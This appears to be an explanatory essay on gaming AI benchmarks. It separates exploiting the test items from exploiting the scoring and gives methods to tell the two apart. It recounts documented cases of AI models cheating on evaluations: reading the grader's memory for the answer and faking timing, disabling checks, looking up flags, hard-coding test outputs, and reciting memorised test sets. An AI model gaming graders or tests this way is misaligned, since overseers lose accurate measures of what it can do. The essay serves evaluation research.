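# Gaming the Questions and Gaming the Scoring in AI Evaluation

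## The parts of an evaluation and what Goodhart's law says about them

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. It becomes a benchmark when many research groups use it to compare their systems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric, which together represent a task or set of abilities. A system can gain undeserved points through either the particular questions in the dataset or the metric that turns its answers into a number. The phrase "gaming the benchmark" covers both, but they are different problems and often need different fixes.

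People care a good deal about the resulting scores. Wohnig and colleagues mention reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to reach top scores on a single benchmark, the puzzle collection ARC-AGI.

### One exam, taken apart

Take a medical exam of 100 questions, each with four options lettered A to D.

The designers want to measure medical knowledge. Testing specialists call the ability or tendency that an evaluation is meant to measure its construct. Nobody can observe medical knowledge directly, so the designers write questions, or items. The 100 items are a sample of the many thousands that the designers could have written, and they matter mainly as evidence of how a candidate would do on the rest.

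The answer key is the stored list of correct answers, here 100 letters. In a programming evaluation the key might hold reference solutions instead.

The scoring rule turns answers into points. In this exam, a match with the key earns one point, a wrong or blank answer earns nothing, and the final score is the total. Adding up the points is part of the rule too. A candidate who knows all of pharmacology and no anatomy can get the same total as someone with patchy knowledge of both, and a designer who considers this a bad result has to combine the points differently. The rule also rewards guessing. A candidate who knows *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the others will score, on average, *k* + (100 − *k*)/4. That average is 25 for someone who knows none of the answers and 70 for someone who knows 60.

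The grader is the program, person or other AI model that applies the rule. A short program could grade this exam by reading the system's output, picking out a letter and comparing it with the key. But a grader can misapply the rule. If a system writes "the second option is correct", the program may find no letter and award nothing, even though the answer is right and should earn a point under the rule.

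The last part is the rewards for a high score, which lie outside the test itself and give people a reason to game it. A high score may bring a top place in a public ranking, customers, or a published paper. During training, the score itself may be the signal that shapes the system.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law, the best-known account of what happens once people rely on a measure, began as a joke about monetary policy. Goodhart (1997) describes its origin in *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career as an economist. The Bank of England had asked him whether the British demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold, could be predicted from their incomes and from interest rates. He found a quite stable relationship, both for a narrow measure of money (M1) and for a broad one (£M3) that also counted interest-bearing deposits. The Bank had used direct controls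 to limit bank lending for most of three decades. It used his result to argue for dropping them, since a stable relationship would let it steer the quantity of money through interest rates alone.

The new system started in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of Goodhart estimating it. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of regime, because banks, free of the old controls, competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Such deposits raised £M3 but gave the Bank very little information about the wider economy.

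The relationship for M1 stayed stable throughout. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator. The British case is less clear evidence of this than it looks, because competition for interest-bearing deposits would have disturbed £M3 whether or not the Bank had been monitoring it.

Goodhart made the observation in a footnote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to what became "Goodhart's law". In the original wording, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law concerns real regularities, not spurious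 ones. They hold because of the institutions that existed when the data were collected. The medical exam also depends on such institutions. Among students who have never seen the questions, a high score goes with medical knowledge. This need not hold for a system that has read a large part of the internet, possibly including the questions.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion in the 1970s from studying social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says his version arguably came first. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it tracks. Goodhart's wording does not include this effect on the social processes.

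One of Campbell's examples came from school experiments in Texarkana, where private contractors earned money according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. Another example concerned police forces under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. These deals distorted both the reported share of solved crimes and the sentencing of burglars.

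Most people now know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities, and she credited the idea to a chapter by Keith Hoskin from the year before. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, notes that the remark was about examination performance. Her example was the upper second-class degree. As more students expect to get one, employers can learn less from it about any particular graduate.

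The statements differ in substance. Goodhart wrote that a relationship between quantities will "tend to" break down when a policymaker tries to exploit it. Under Campbell's law, the more a measure is used to make decisions, the more it is subject to corruption. Strathern's sentence applies to every measure that becomes a target, without qualification, which makes it the most quotable of the three and, read literally, the least accurate. A benchmark score can be everybody's target and still carry information. How much it carries depends on how hard people try to raise it and what methods they use.

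### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the routes into four types. In their notation, *G* is the true goal and *M* is the measure that stands in for it. The regulator is whoever acts on *M* because they cannot see *G*, for instance by accepting only cases where *M* reaches some threshold *c*. For the medical exam, *G* is medical knowledge, *M* is the score, and the regulator might be a hospital that will only consider systems scoring 75 or more. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between *M* and *G* collapse. The benchmark examples below are based on the exam and are not Manheim and Garrabrant's own.

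The simplest model of the **regressional** variant is *M* = *G* + noise. Selecting for a high *M* selects partly for a high *G* and partly for lucky noise. Suppose fifty systems sit the exam, and each knows exactly 60 answers and guesses independently at the remaining 40. They average 70 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The best of the fifty will typically score around 76, pass the hospital's threshold, and drop back to about 70 on the next exam. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant because only a perfect measure avoids it. It is also fairly mild, because when systems do differ in knowledge, the high scorers will usually still be better than average, though by less than their scores suggest.

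In the **extremal** form of Goodhart's law, a measure may track the goal over the ordinary range but stop doing so at the far end. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. Suppose that four of the 100 letters in the exam's answer key are wrong. This hardly matters for candidates who score between 40 and 80. But a doctor who answers every question correctly scores 96, so above that point a higher score is no longer evidence of more medical knowledge. A system that scores 99 must have matched at least three of the wrong letters, by luck, by sharing the key-writer's mistakes, or by having seen the key.

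In the **causal** variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Someone who builds many windmills at a site because it is windy may slow the wind there. Similarly, a developer who sincerely wants a better medical system might use an exam as a guide, notice that knowledgeable systems score well, and drill the system on thousands of four-option questions. The system learns that the longest option is often right, so its score rises without any improvement in its medical ability.

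The **adversarial** variant needs a second party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which they treat as possibly legendary, of British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. In their model, the reward makes the second party want *M* in addition to what it already wanted. That party then looks for another cause of *M* that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant, and changes it. If hospitals buy from the top scorer, a developer who wants sales has a reason to look for such a cause. An obvious one is previous exposure to the questions, which the exam's designers had assumed was zero.

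The variants often occur together, and whether a case is causal or adversarial depends on who is acting. Altering grades is causal when only the teacher who alters them relies on them, but adversarial when the teacher does it to impress a school inspector.

### Which part fails

In all of these models, *M* is a single number that doesn't separate the questions, key, rule and grader. This simplification is sensible for a general theory, but it means that nobody can tell from Goodhart's law which part of an evaluation will fail.

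Two systems could both score 100 on the medical exam. One has memorised the leaked questions and their correct letters. The other answers every question with "A, B, C, D", because the grading program awards the point whenever the correct letter appears anywhere in the output. If the developers did this to increase sales, both cases are adversarial, and Goodhart's law applies equally to both. But new questions would expose only the first system, and a better grading program would stop only the second. Memorising the answers is item gaming, which exploits the particular questions, while listing every letter is scoring gaming, which exploits the scoring rule or the grader.

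The other variants of Goodhart's law can also arise in either the questions or the scoring. For example, noise can come from which questions happen to be on the exam or from a tired human marker.

### Who does the gaming

The obvious candidate is the developer, who chooses the training data and what to submit. Wohnig and colleagues observe that AI evaluations mostly lack the proctors, identity checks and appeals of serious human exams. Teams may train on test questions, submit as often as they like, or report only their better results, often without breaking any current norm. Repeated submission can raise a score even when no test questions have leaked. If a developer enters fifty versions of one system and publishes the best score, the effect is the same as with the fifty lucky guessers above, but within a single company.

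Training can also lead a system to exploit a scoring flaw without anyone choosing to do so. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the system's outputs, and the training process adjusts the system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Suppose that the training grader has the same flaw as the careless program above, and that one output in a thousand happens to list all four letters. That output earns full marks, so training makes it more common, and after enough rounds the system may list all four letters routinely. The developer might first learn of this from the exam, if at all.

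Finally, the model itself can act while the test is running. A model that can only print a letter has few options, but one that can search the web, open files and run commands might come across the answer key online or in the folder where the grading program keeps it.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. Test questions circulate on public websites, and developers collect trillions of words of training text. Wohnig and colleagues call contamination at that scale increasingly inevitable. A training process has no meaningful intentions. A model that looks up an answer may be following its instructions literally, and its score can't show whether it "knew better". Even the Texarkana contractors defended themselves, arguing that their contract defined the goal as higher scores on that one test and that they had delivered them.

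A score can mislead even when nobody games the evaluation. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This lowers those five models' scores and makes any later model look better by comparison. In their more extreme example, two models are equally able, and each can solve half of all the tasks in some field. If the test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100 per cent and the second scores zero.

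## How to tell the two kinds of gaming apart

The two systems each scored 100 on the medical exam without earning it, but for different reasons. An evaluator can find out which reason applies by changing one part of the exam, keeping the rest the same, and seeing whether the score drops. Two such checks are enough for a working definition of item gaming and scoring gaming, which are not standard terms in the field.

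In a fresh-item test, the evaluator has the system answer new questions of the same kind, with the same scoring rule and grader. The system that memorised the leaked letters drops to the score its medical knowledge can earn, while the one that lists every letter still scores 100. Changing the items removes the points gained by item gaming, because those points come from knowing the particular items or fitting to them without having the ability they are meant to measure.

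In a re-scoring test, the evaluator keeps the system's outputs and grades them again more carefully. A doctor might read each output and award a point only if the system has settled on the right option. This time the memoriser keeps its 100 and the other system drops to zero. Careful grading removes the points gained by gaming the scoring, because the scoring rule or the grader gave them for something other than the construct.

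The doctor has to judge only the answer, not how the system got it. Otherwise re-scoring would also remove the points for memorised answers, and the two tests would no longer measure different things.

### Splitting an inflated score

Most real cases will be mixtures. Suppose a system scores 80 on a public exam. On 100 fresh questions, under the same rule, it scores 65. A careful examiner then reads its answers to the fresh questions and finds that only 55 deserve a point. The public score is 25 points too high, and the excess splits as follows:

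Inflation = [score on old items − score on fresh items] + [score on fresh items − careful judgement of the same outputs]

= [80 − 65] + [65 − 55] = 15 + 10

So 15 points come from item gaming and 10 from scoring gaming. The two brackets always add up to the whole gap because the score on fresh items cancels out. A drop of 15 points is realistic, since *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) puts the reported inflation from contamination at between a few and twenty points.

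The split can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the examiner had started by re-scoring the old questions. Suppose also that the system had answered 75 of them correctly, 20 of those only because it had memorised them, and that the careless grader had added 5 points. Re-scoring would then remove 5 points, and changing the questions would remove the other 20. The total drop is still 25 points, but 20 now come from the questions and 5 from the scoring, instead of 15 and 10. The shares change because a scoring flaw can only add points where the system would otherwise have lost them. The system missed 45 of the fresh questions but only 25 of the old ones, because it had memorised the answers to another 20.

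Averaging the two orders gives 17.5 and 7.5, but the average is no more correct than either order. A practical reason to change the questions first is that the second bracket then measures how much the scoring flaw raises the score on questions the system has never seen, which are the ones a hospital cares about.

Both brackets also contain errors unrelated to gaming. A drop on fresh items could mean only that the fresh items are harder. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a way to detect contamination from a model's internal activity, addresses a version of this problem. It compares a model's accuracy on the items that look most and least contaminated, but warns that the comparison may be circular, because easy items are shorter, follow templates more often and are more likely to appear online. Its remedy is to measure each item's difficulty by the share of a panel of reference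 models that answer it correctly, then resample so that both groups have the same spread of difficulty. The reference models should be older than the benchmark or have verifiably clean training data. The same correction would work for old and fresh exam questions.

Any drop in score is also subject to ordinary sampling error. With 100 questions in each set, a fall from 80 to 65 has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true drop could plausibly be from 3 to 27 points.

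Re-scoring avoids that error because it uses the same outputs twice, but it depends on the judge. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a study of automatically built benchmarks for AI agents, added a second judge from a different model family. The second judge ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher, a difference larger than the entire scoring term in the example above. An evaluator who reports 10 points of scoring gaming therefore needs to name the judge and, ideally, show that a second judge gives similar scores as well as the same ranking.

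The scoring term is also a net figure. The program that failed to find a letter in "the second option is correct" withheld a deserved point, so a difference of 10 could be 14 undeserved points minus 4 deserved points that the system was denied. A positive figure also doesn't prove that anyone exploited the scoring. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a book chapter. It read the file, stopped without writing anything, and received full marks for an empty submission. Careful grading removes the whole score, which adds to the scoring term even though the agent did nothing to exploit the scoring.

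Shao and colleagues define the Mislead gap as the score an agent gets through a shortcut minus the score on the same task without the shortcut. For the empty summary, the gap was 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is a good measure of one known shortcut's effect, but it doesn't distinguish shortcuts in the questions from shortcuts in the scoring because it works for both alike.

In practice the scoring decision can matter far more than ten points. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and expressed the result as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It then worked out the horizon in three ways:

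- about 11.3 hours if every cheating attempt counts as a failure (95 per cent interval: 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if the attempts are left out (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, and the last is well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. The spread comes from re-scoring, since the runs were the same each time, but it doesn't measure scoring gaming alone, because METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, which a judge who looked only at the final answer would have accepted.

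### CAISI's two categories

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, uses a similar division. Its staff built a tool in which language models search the records of past evaluations for cheating, and people then checked each successful case. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". It describes two kinds: solution contamination, in which the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, in which the model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to score highly without doing the task in the intended spirit.

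Each percentage in the table is a lower bound on the share of logs in which a model succeeded by cheating.

| Benchmark | Task | What models did | Category | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string, the "flag", by breaking into a system or examining its files | Searched the web for the flag or a walkthrough | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real past bug in open-source software | Looked up a newer version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
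| SWE-bench Verified | Same | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Attack a server through one specified vulnerability | Crashed the server by other means | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The two tests give the same classifications as CAISI in these cases. A flag copied from a walkthrough is correct, so re-scoring doesn't change the result, but the method fails on a new challenge that nobody has written up. In the CVE-Bench case, the grader only checked whether the server had gone down. A model can overwhelm the server with traffic whichever vulnerability the task names, so changing the items doesn't lower its score. It loses the point once a judge checks whether it used the named vulnerability.

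Item gaming is the wider category, however. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, which happens during the test, from the presence of benchmark data in a model's training data. A model can look up the solution to a task that is newer than the model and so could not have been memorised. Conversely, a model that remembers a bug fix from its training can write it down without searching, and a reviewer who scans the transcript for suspicious actions will find none. The 0.1 per cent for SWE-bench Verified therefore measures lookups but not memorisation.

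The percentages are easy to misread even as measures of cheating during the test, because they pool several models and the cases came from only a few of them. OpenAI's o4-mini accounted for all the test overfitting that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified. It overfitted in 5 of 498 tasks, so its own rate was about 1 per cent. CAISI's internal CVE-Bench had 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed cases and that the logs were old and collected for other purposes. The table leaves out unsuccessful attempts, which were much more common. Every model in the Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, but none guessed correctly.

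A later analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to cheat instead of successes. The Decoder reports that, among five models tested on cybersecurity tasks, the rate ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These figures cannot show that cheating has grown since CAISI's study, because the two studies used different models and tasks and counted different things.

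The two institutes also define cheating differently. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating only if it falls outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. CAISI's *Background* uses the evaluator's intent as the standard, regardless of whether the prompt stated a rule or what the model did or should have understood. CAISI's standard seems better for questions about scores, because a point that doesn't reflect the ability being tested is undeserved even if no instruction forbade the method.

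A judge can apply the evaluator's intent only if it is written down precisely. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its own prompts were unclear. On CVE-Bench, the prompts did not tell models to use the specified vulnerability, and they forbade looking up "any additional information" about it. Yet CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download and study the target's source code, as human researchers do. The new prompt allows the download and requires models to use the specified vulnerability. Under the old wording, a strict judge would have failed some runs that CAISI considered legitimate.

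### A sorting network and its 300 inputs

So far the questions and the scoring have been separate objects. In many tasks for AI agents they aren't.

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the values at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The same list is used whatever the values are, so it has to sort every possible input. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent designs a network for 16 values with as few comparators as possible.

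Such a network can be checked completely because, by the 0-1 principle, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any values, and there are only 2^16 = 65,536 such sequences of length 16. The grader that the agent works with checks about 300 inputs, less than half a per cent of that number. An independent evaluator, which the agent can't access, checks all 65,536. The agent can therefore remove comparators until the network only just passes those 300 checks, and get a high score for its small size.

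If the evaluator swaps that network's 300 inputs for 300 new ones, the network will very probably get some of them wrong, though the chance depends on its error rate. A network that fails on 1 per cent of all inputs has a 95 per cent chance of failing on at least one of 300 random inputs (1 − 0.99^300). For a network that fails on 0.1 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent. If the evaluator re-scores the network on all 65,536 inputs, the network is certain to fail.

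A badly fitted network therefore fails both tests, and the decomposition stops being informative. Suppose a network gets 100 points if it sorts every input the grader tries and zero otherwise. A badly fitted one scores 100 on the old inputs, zero on fresh ones and zero under the full check. All 100 points count as item gaming if the inputs are changed first, and as scoring gaming if the re-scoring comes first. The order of the steps affects how all 100 points are classified, compared with 5 points in the exam example.

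This happens because the 300 inputs serve two purposes. They are a sample from a larger set, like the questions on an exam, and the network has been fitted to that sample. The grader also uses them to decide whether a single answer, the network, is correct. Replacing them therefore changes both the items and the grading.

A very similar task has no such ambiguity. Shao and colleagues describe a task from a benchmark called AutoLab in which the agent has to search for a small sorting network for 16 inputs. The task's metadata pointed to a publicly available network with 60 comparators, which the task treated as optimal. The agent submitted that network and got full marks. The network correctly sorts all 65,536 binary inputs, so a stricter check would also accept it. But the agent hadn't done any searching, and a problem without a published solution would show whether it could. This is purely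 item gaming if the evaluators wanted to measure search, though an engineer who just needed a good network would have been happy with the result.

### An agent that fitted the match format

In CoreWars, small programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, includes a task in which the agent writes a warrior. Shao and colleagues report that the grader predictably played the warrior against each opponent in a block of 100 rounds, and that a small memory store carried over between rounds.

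Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, used this structure to write a warrior that alternates between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, counts each one's wins, and uses the better one for the rest of the block. Shao and colleagues classify this as an exploit because the task was to design one robust warrior, and they say it wouldn't carry over to a different opponent or to matches without the persistent memory.

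They are right about the memory, because a warrior that can't remember earlier rounds can't learn from them. The point about opponents is more doubtful. A warrior that tries two strategies and keeps the better one adapts to each opponent, so it should cope with a new opponent as long as either strategy works. Shao and colleagues don't report a rematch that would settle this. The score might well hold up in a fresh-item test that changes only the opponents, but drop sharply in one that also resets the memory between rounds.

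Re-scoring doesn't resolve the case either, because the judge would first have to decide what makes a good warrior. Core War hobbyists have long written warriors that switch strategy based on earlier results, so a judge from that community might consider the entry competent. A judge who wanted a single strong strategy would mark it down.

The agent had fitted its warrior to the format, which every match in the test shared. It had not memorised particular opponents or tricked the program that counted wins. The designers have to decide whether the format is incidental, like the typeface of an exam, or part of the skill they want to measure, like the rules of chess, before either test can produce a result.

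### Hidden unit tests

Unit tests are short programs that run submitted code and compare the result with the expected one. Coding benchmarks rely heavily on them, and their developers often hide some from the agent. Each hidden test contains an input and a correct output, so it resembles an exam question with its answer key. Together, the tests also serve as the scoring rule, because they determine how many points the agent's program gets.

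Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 large programming tasks around this arrangement. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database program, the visible tests might cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test puts all of them into one query. Both sets belong to the same task, and Zhao and colleagues designed the hidden tests to demand nothing that the specification and the visible tests don't already require. They define the reward hacking gap as

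Δ = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

All the models tested could pass nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and it reached 100 points for tasks above 25,000 lines. In one extreme case, an agent that had to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, produced a 2,900-line table that stored the known test inputs.

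Δ is the result of re-scoring, because the agent writes nothing new and the evaluator grades its finished program again by a stricter method. One could also describe Δ as the result of a fresh-item test, since the hidden tests contain new inputs. The lookup table clearly fails on either description.

Many of the other gaps may not involve gaming in any strong sense. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests. But they also found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would expect if those models weren't gaming the tests and couldn't get the parts of a large program to work together. Combined tests are harder than tests of single features, just as a new exam can be harder than the old one. Δ is therefore good evidence that the visible score is too high, but weaker evidence of what made it too high.

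How the evaluator picks the hidden tests also matters. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems and randomly held back 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Hidden tests drawn from the same pool as the visible ones work well against code that stores the visible tests' answers. On problems with clear specifications, Gabor and colleagues found no hard-coded solution that passed every test. These hidden tests work less well against heuristics, which aren't general solutions but happen to be right on most inputs in the pool. For example, if zero is the correct answer for nearly all large inputs, a program can solve the small ones by brute force and return zero for the rest.

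In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a heuristic of this general kind, because the problem's test cases covered the possibilities poorly. Reading the code revealed the heuristic. The two kinds of gaming can therefore be distinguished even within a set of unit tests. Fresh inputs expose the code that stored answers, because it was fitted to particular inputs. The heuristic was fitted to the whole pool, so exposing it requires better grading rather than more inputs from that pool.

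### When the grader holds the answer

Sometimes the system can find the answer because the grader has to compute it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The grader computed the correct result, ran o3's program, compared the two results and measured the time. o3's program searched the running grader's memory for the result it had already computed and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

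This trick also works on new inputs, because the grader computes a new correct result and the program finds that one too. Re-scoring catches it only if the judge examines the program itself, since the returned numbers are correct. A judge who reads the program, or times it on a machine where the grader's result isn't available, will see that it isn't fast. The task was to write a fast program, so the program is the output that matters, and by that standard this is scoring gaming. It is harder to classify in CAISI's terms, because the model exploited the automated scoring but did so by reaching information that reveals the solution, which is how CAISI describes solution contamination.

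An incident at CAISI shows how both tests can miss gaming. Agents working on a Cybench challenge found the flag in a configuration file, where someone had accidentally left it. The submitted flag was correct, so re-scoring the output would not reveal a problem. If the evaluators had built new challenges from the same template and repeated the mistake, the agents could have read those flags too. Their score would have stayed high on the fresh items, and they would have passed both tests even if they had gained every point without the ability being measured. To catch this, the evaluators would have to read the transcripts or build the fresh challenges in a clean environment.

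A fresh test item must replace everything within the model's reach that bears on the answer. New questions are enough for a multiple-choice exam, but testing an agent that can open files also requires replacing the relevant files.

### Who is sitting the exam

The two kinds of gaming are clearly distinct when each question gets its own answer, that answer is graded against a separate key, and the system can't see the key or the grader during the test. The medical exam and most multiple-choice benchmarks work this way. In these tests, the evaluator can change either the questions or the grading without changing the other.

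When the task is to build something, much of the ambiguity disappears once the evaluator specifies what is being tested. If the sorting network is being tested, the items are its inputs, and fitting the network to 300 of them is item gaming. If the agent is being tested, the item is the whole task of designing a network, and the 300 inputs are part of the grader. An agent given a new design task and 300 other inputs to work with can fit those as well. Its score stays high when the task changes and falls only when someone checks the networks properly, so this is scoring gaming.

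The same reading applies to SpecBench. Scores on the visible tests stayed high across all 30 tasks but dropped when the hidden tests re-scored the finished programs. So if the agent is the candidate, the inflation comes from the scoring. If the candidate is instead one finished program, the lookup table is as clear a case of memorised items as a leaked exam.

People who evaluate AI systems usually want to know about the agent, because they will give it other tasks later. For them, it is more useful to count anything that requires a new piece of work from the system as an item, and to count the inputs used to check that work as part of the grader. This convention won't settle the CoreWars case, where people can reasonably disagree about what the task was supposed to measure. But an evaluator whose agent has fitted a sorting network to 300 visible inputs can use it to see that the grader needs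 fixing. The agent could repeat the trick on a new task with another 300 visible inputs, but not if the grader checked all 65,536.

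## How systems exploit the questions

A system that exploits the medical exam's questions may have trained on them and their answers, it may look them up during the exam, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar questions. Testing the system on new questions doesn't remove most of the points gained from practice on similar ones, because that practice also helps with new questions of the same kind. People disagree about whether those points are undeserved.

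### Answers absorbed in training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, mostly from the web. If the text includes a page of exam questions with answers, training makes the model slightly more likely to continue each question with the answer on that page. A single copy usually has little effect, but popular benchmarks appear many times in code repositories, forum posts and papers. After enough repetitions, the model can produce the answer from the wording of the question. Memorising this text helps a great deal with the same question, less with a reworded version, and hardly at all with a new one.

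Early evidence suggested that contamination might not matter much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, searched the model's training text for benchmark items. In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the items were potentially contaminated, but GPT-3 mostly scored about the same on the clean items as on the full sets. The paper concluded that either the search had flagged too many items or contamination had little effect.

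Six years later, some models can recite whole test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. As is usual for base models, each was shown a few solved examples and then a new question. But the study switched off the signals that normally end the output, so the models kept writing after they had answered. It then compared the extra text with the rest of the test set, leaving out everything that had been in the prompt. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, each with its reference solution. One included the original's misspelling "examble".

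The study defines three levels of match. L1 requires the complete question, L2 adds any accompanying material, such as answer options or a reading passage, and L3 adds the reference answer. The text must be identical except for capitalization and spacing. The percentages below use L3, the strictest level.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) |
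|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on all 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
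| Same, with recited items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The last row shows the study's Anti-Hack score, which marks every recited item wrong and moves ERNIE from first place to last. This correction is harsh, because a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised.

The study's figures also support a smaller estimate of how much memorisation raised ERNIE's scores. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.2 per cent, which the Anti-Hack rule cuts to 17.2. Those 17.2 points all come from the 19.9 per cent of problems that ERNIE didn't recite, so it solved about 86 per cent of them. By this estimate, memorisation added around 5 points, compared with 74 under the Anti-Hack rule. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE got about 97 per cent of the unrecited questions right, almost the same as its overall score. The effect seems larger on GPQA, where ERNIE answered 76 per cent of the recited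 questions correctly and 50 per cent of the others, which is close to what the other three models score on the whole set. Its GPQA score of 59 is probably about 9 points too high.

This milder estimate can err in the other direction. Recited questions may be easier than the rest, and a model may have memorised items that it didn't write out. According to the study, a zero in the table does not establish that the training data is clean.

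A match does not always prove exposure, either. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one twin in the prompt can write the other without having seen it before, and all four models produced matches for between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent of the set. The study says not to read these matches as leakage, but still subtracts them in its averages. They account for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek's model loses.

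The corrected score also depends on the choice of level. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and often different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduces 98.8 per cent of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduces both the question and that version's solution in only 6.1 per cent of cases. At L3 its corrected score is therefore 78.7 on HumanEval+ and 3.7 on HumanEval, even though it has plainly seen the questions in both.

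Models can also absorb test material in later stages of training. Schaeffer and Räuker reported in November 2026 that rules found only in Terminal-Bench's hidden tests appeared in 23 per cent of attempts by Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and in none by its predecessor, Kimi K3. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 still applied the old one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the check on a newer version of the benchmark and found apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 1 for K3.

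An automatic judge produced those counts, and some of the rules may be guessable. In one task, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, and it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Any harmony textbook gives the vocal ranges for choirs, so that example is weak evidence on its own. The edited tasks are much better evidence, because a model that was only guessing sensibly would have followed the new instruction.

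### Detecting what a model has seen

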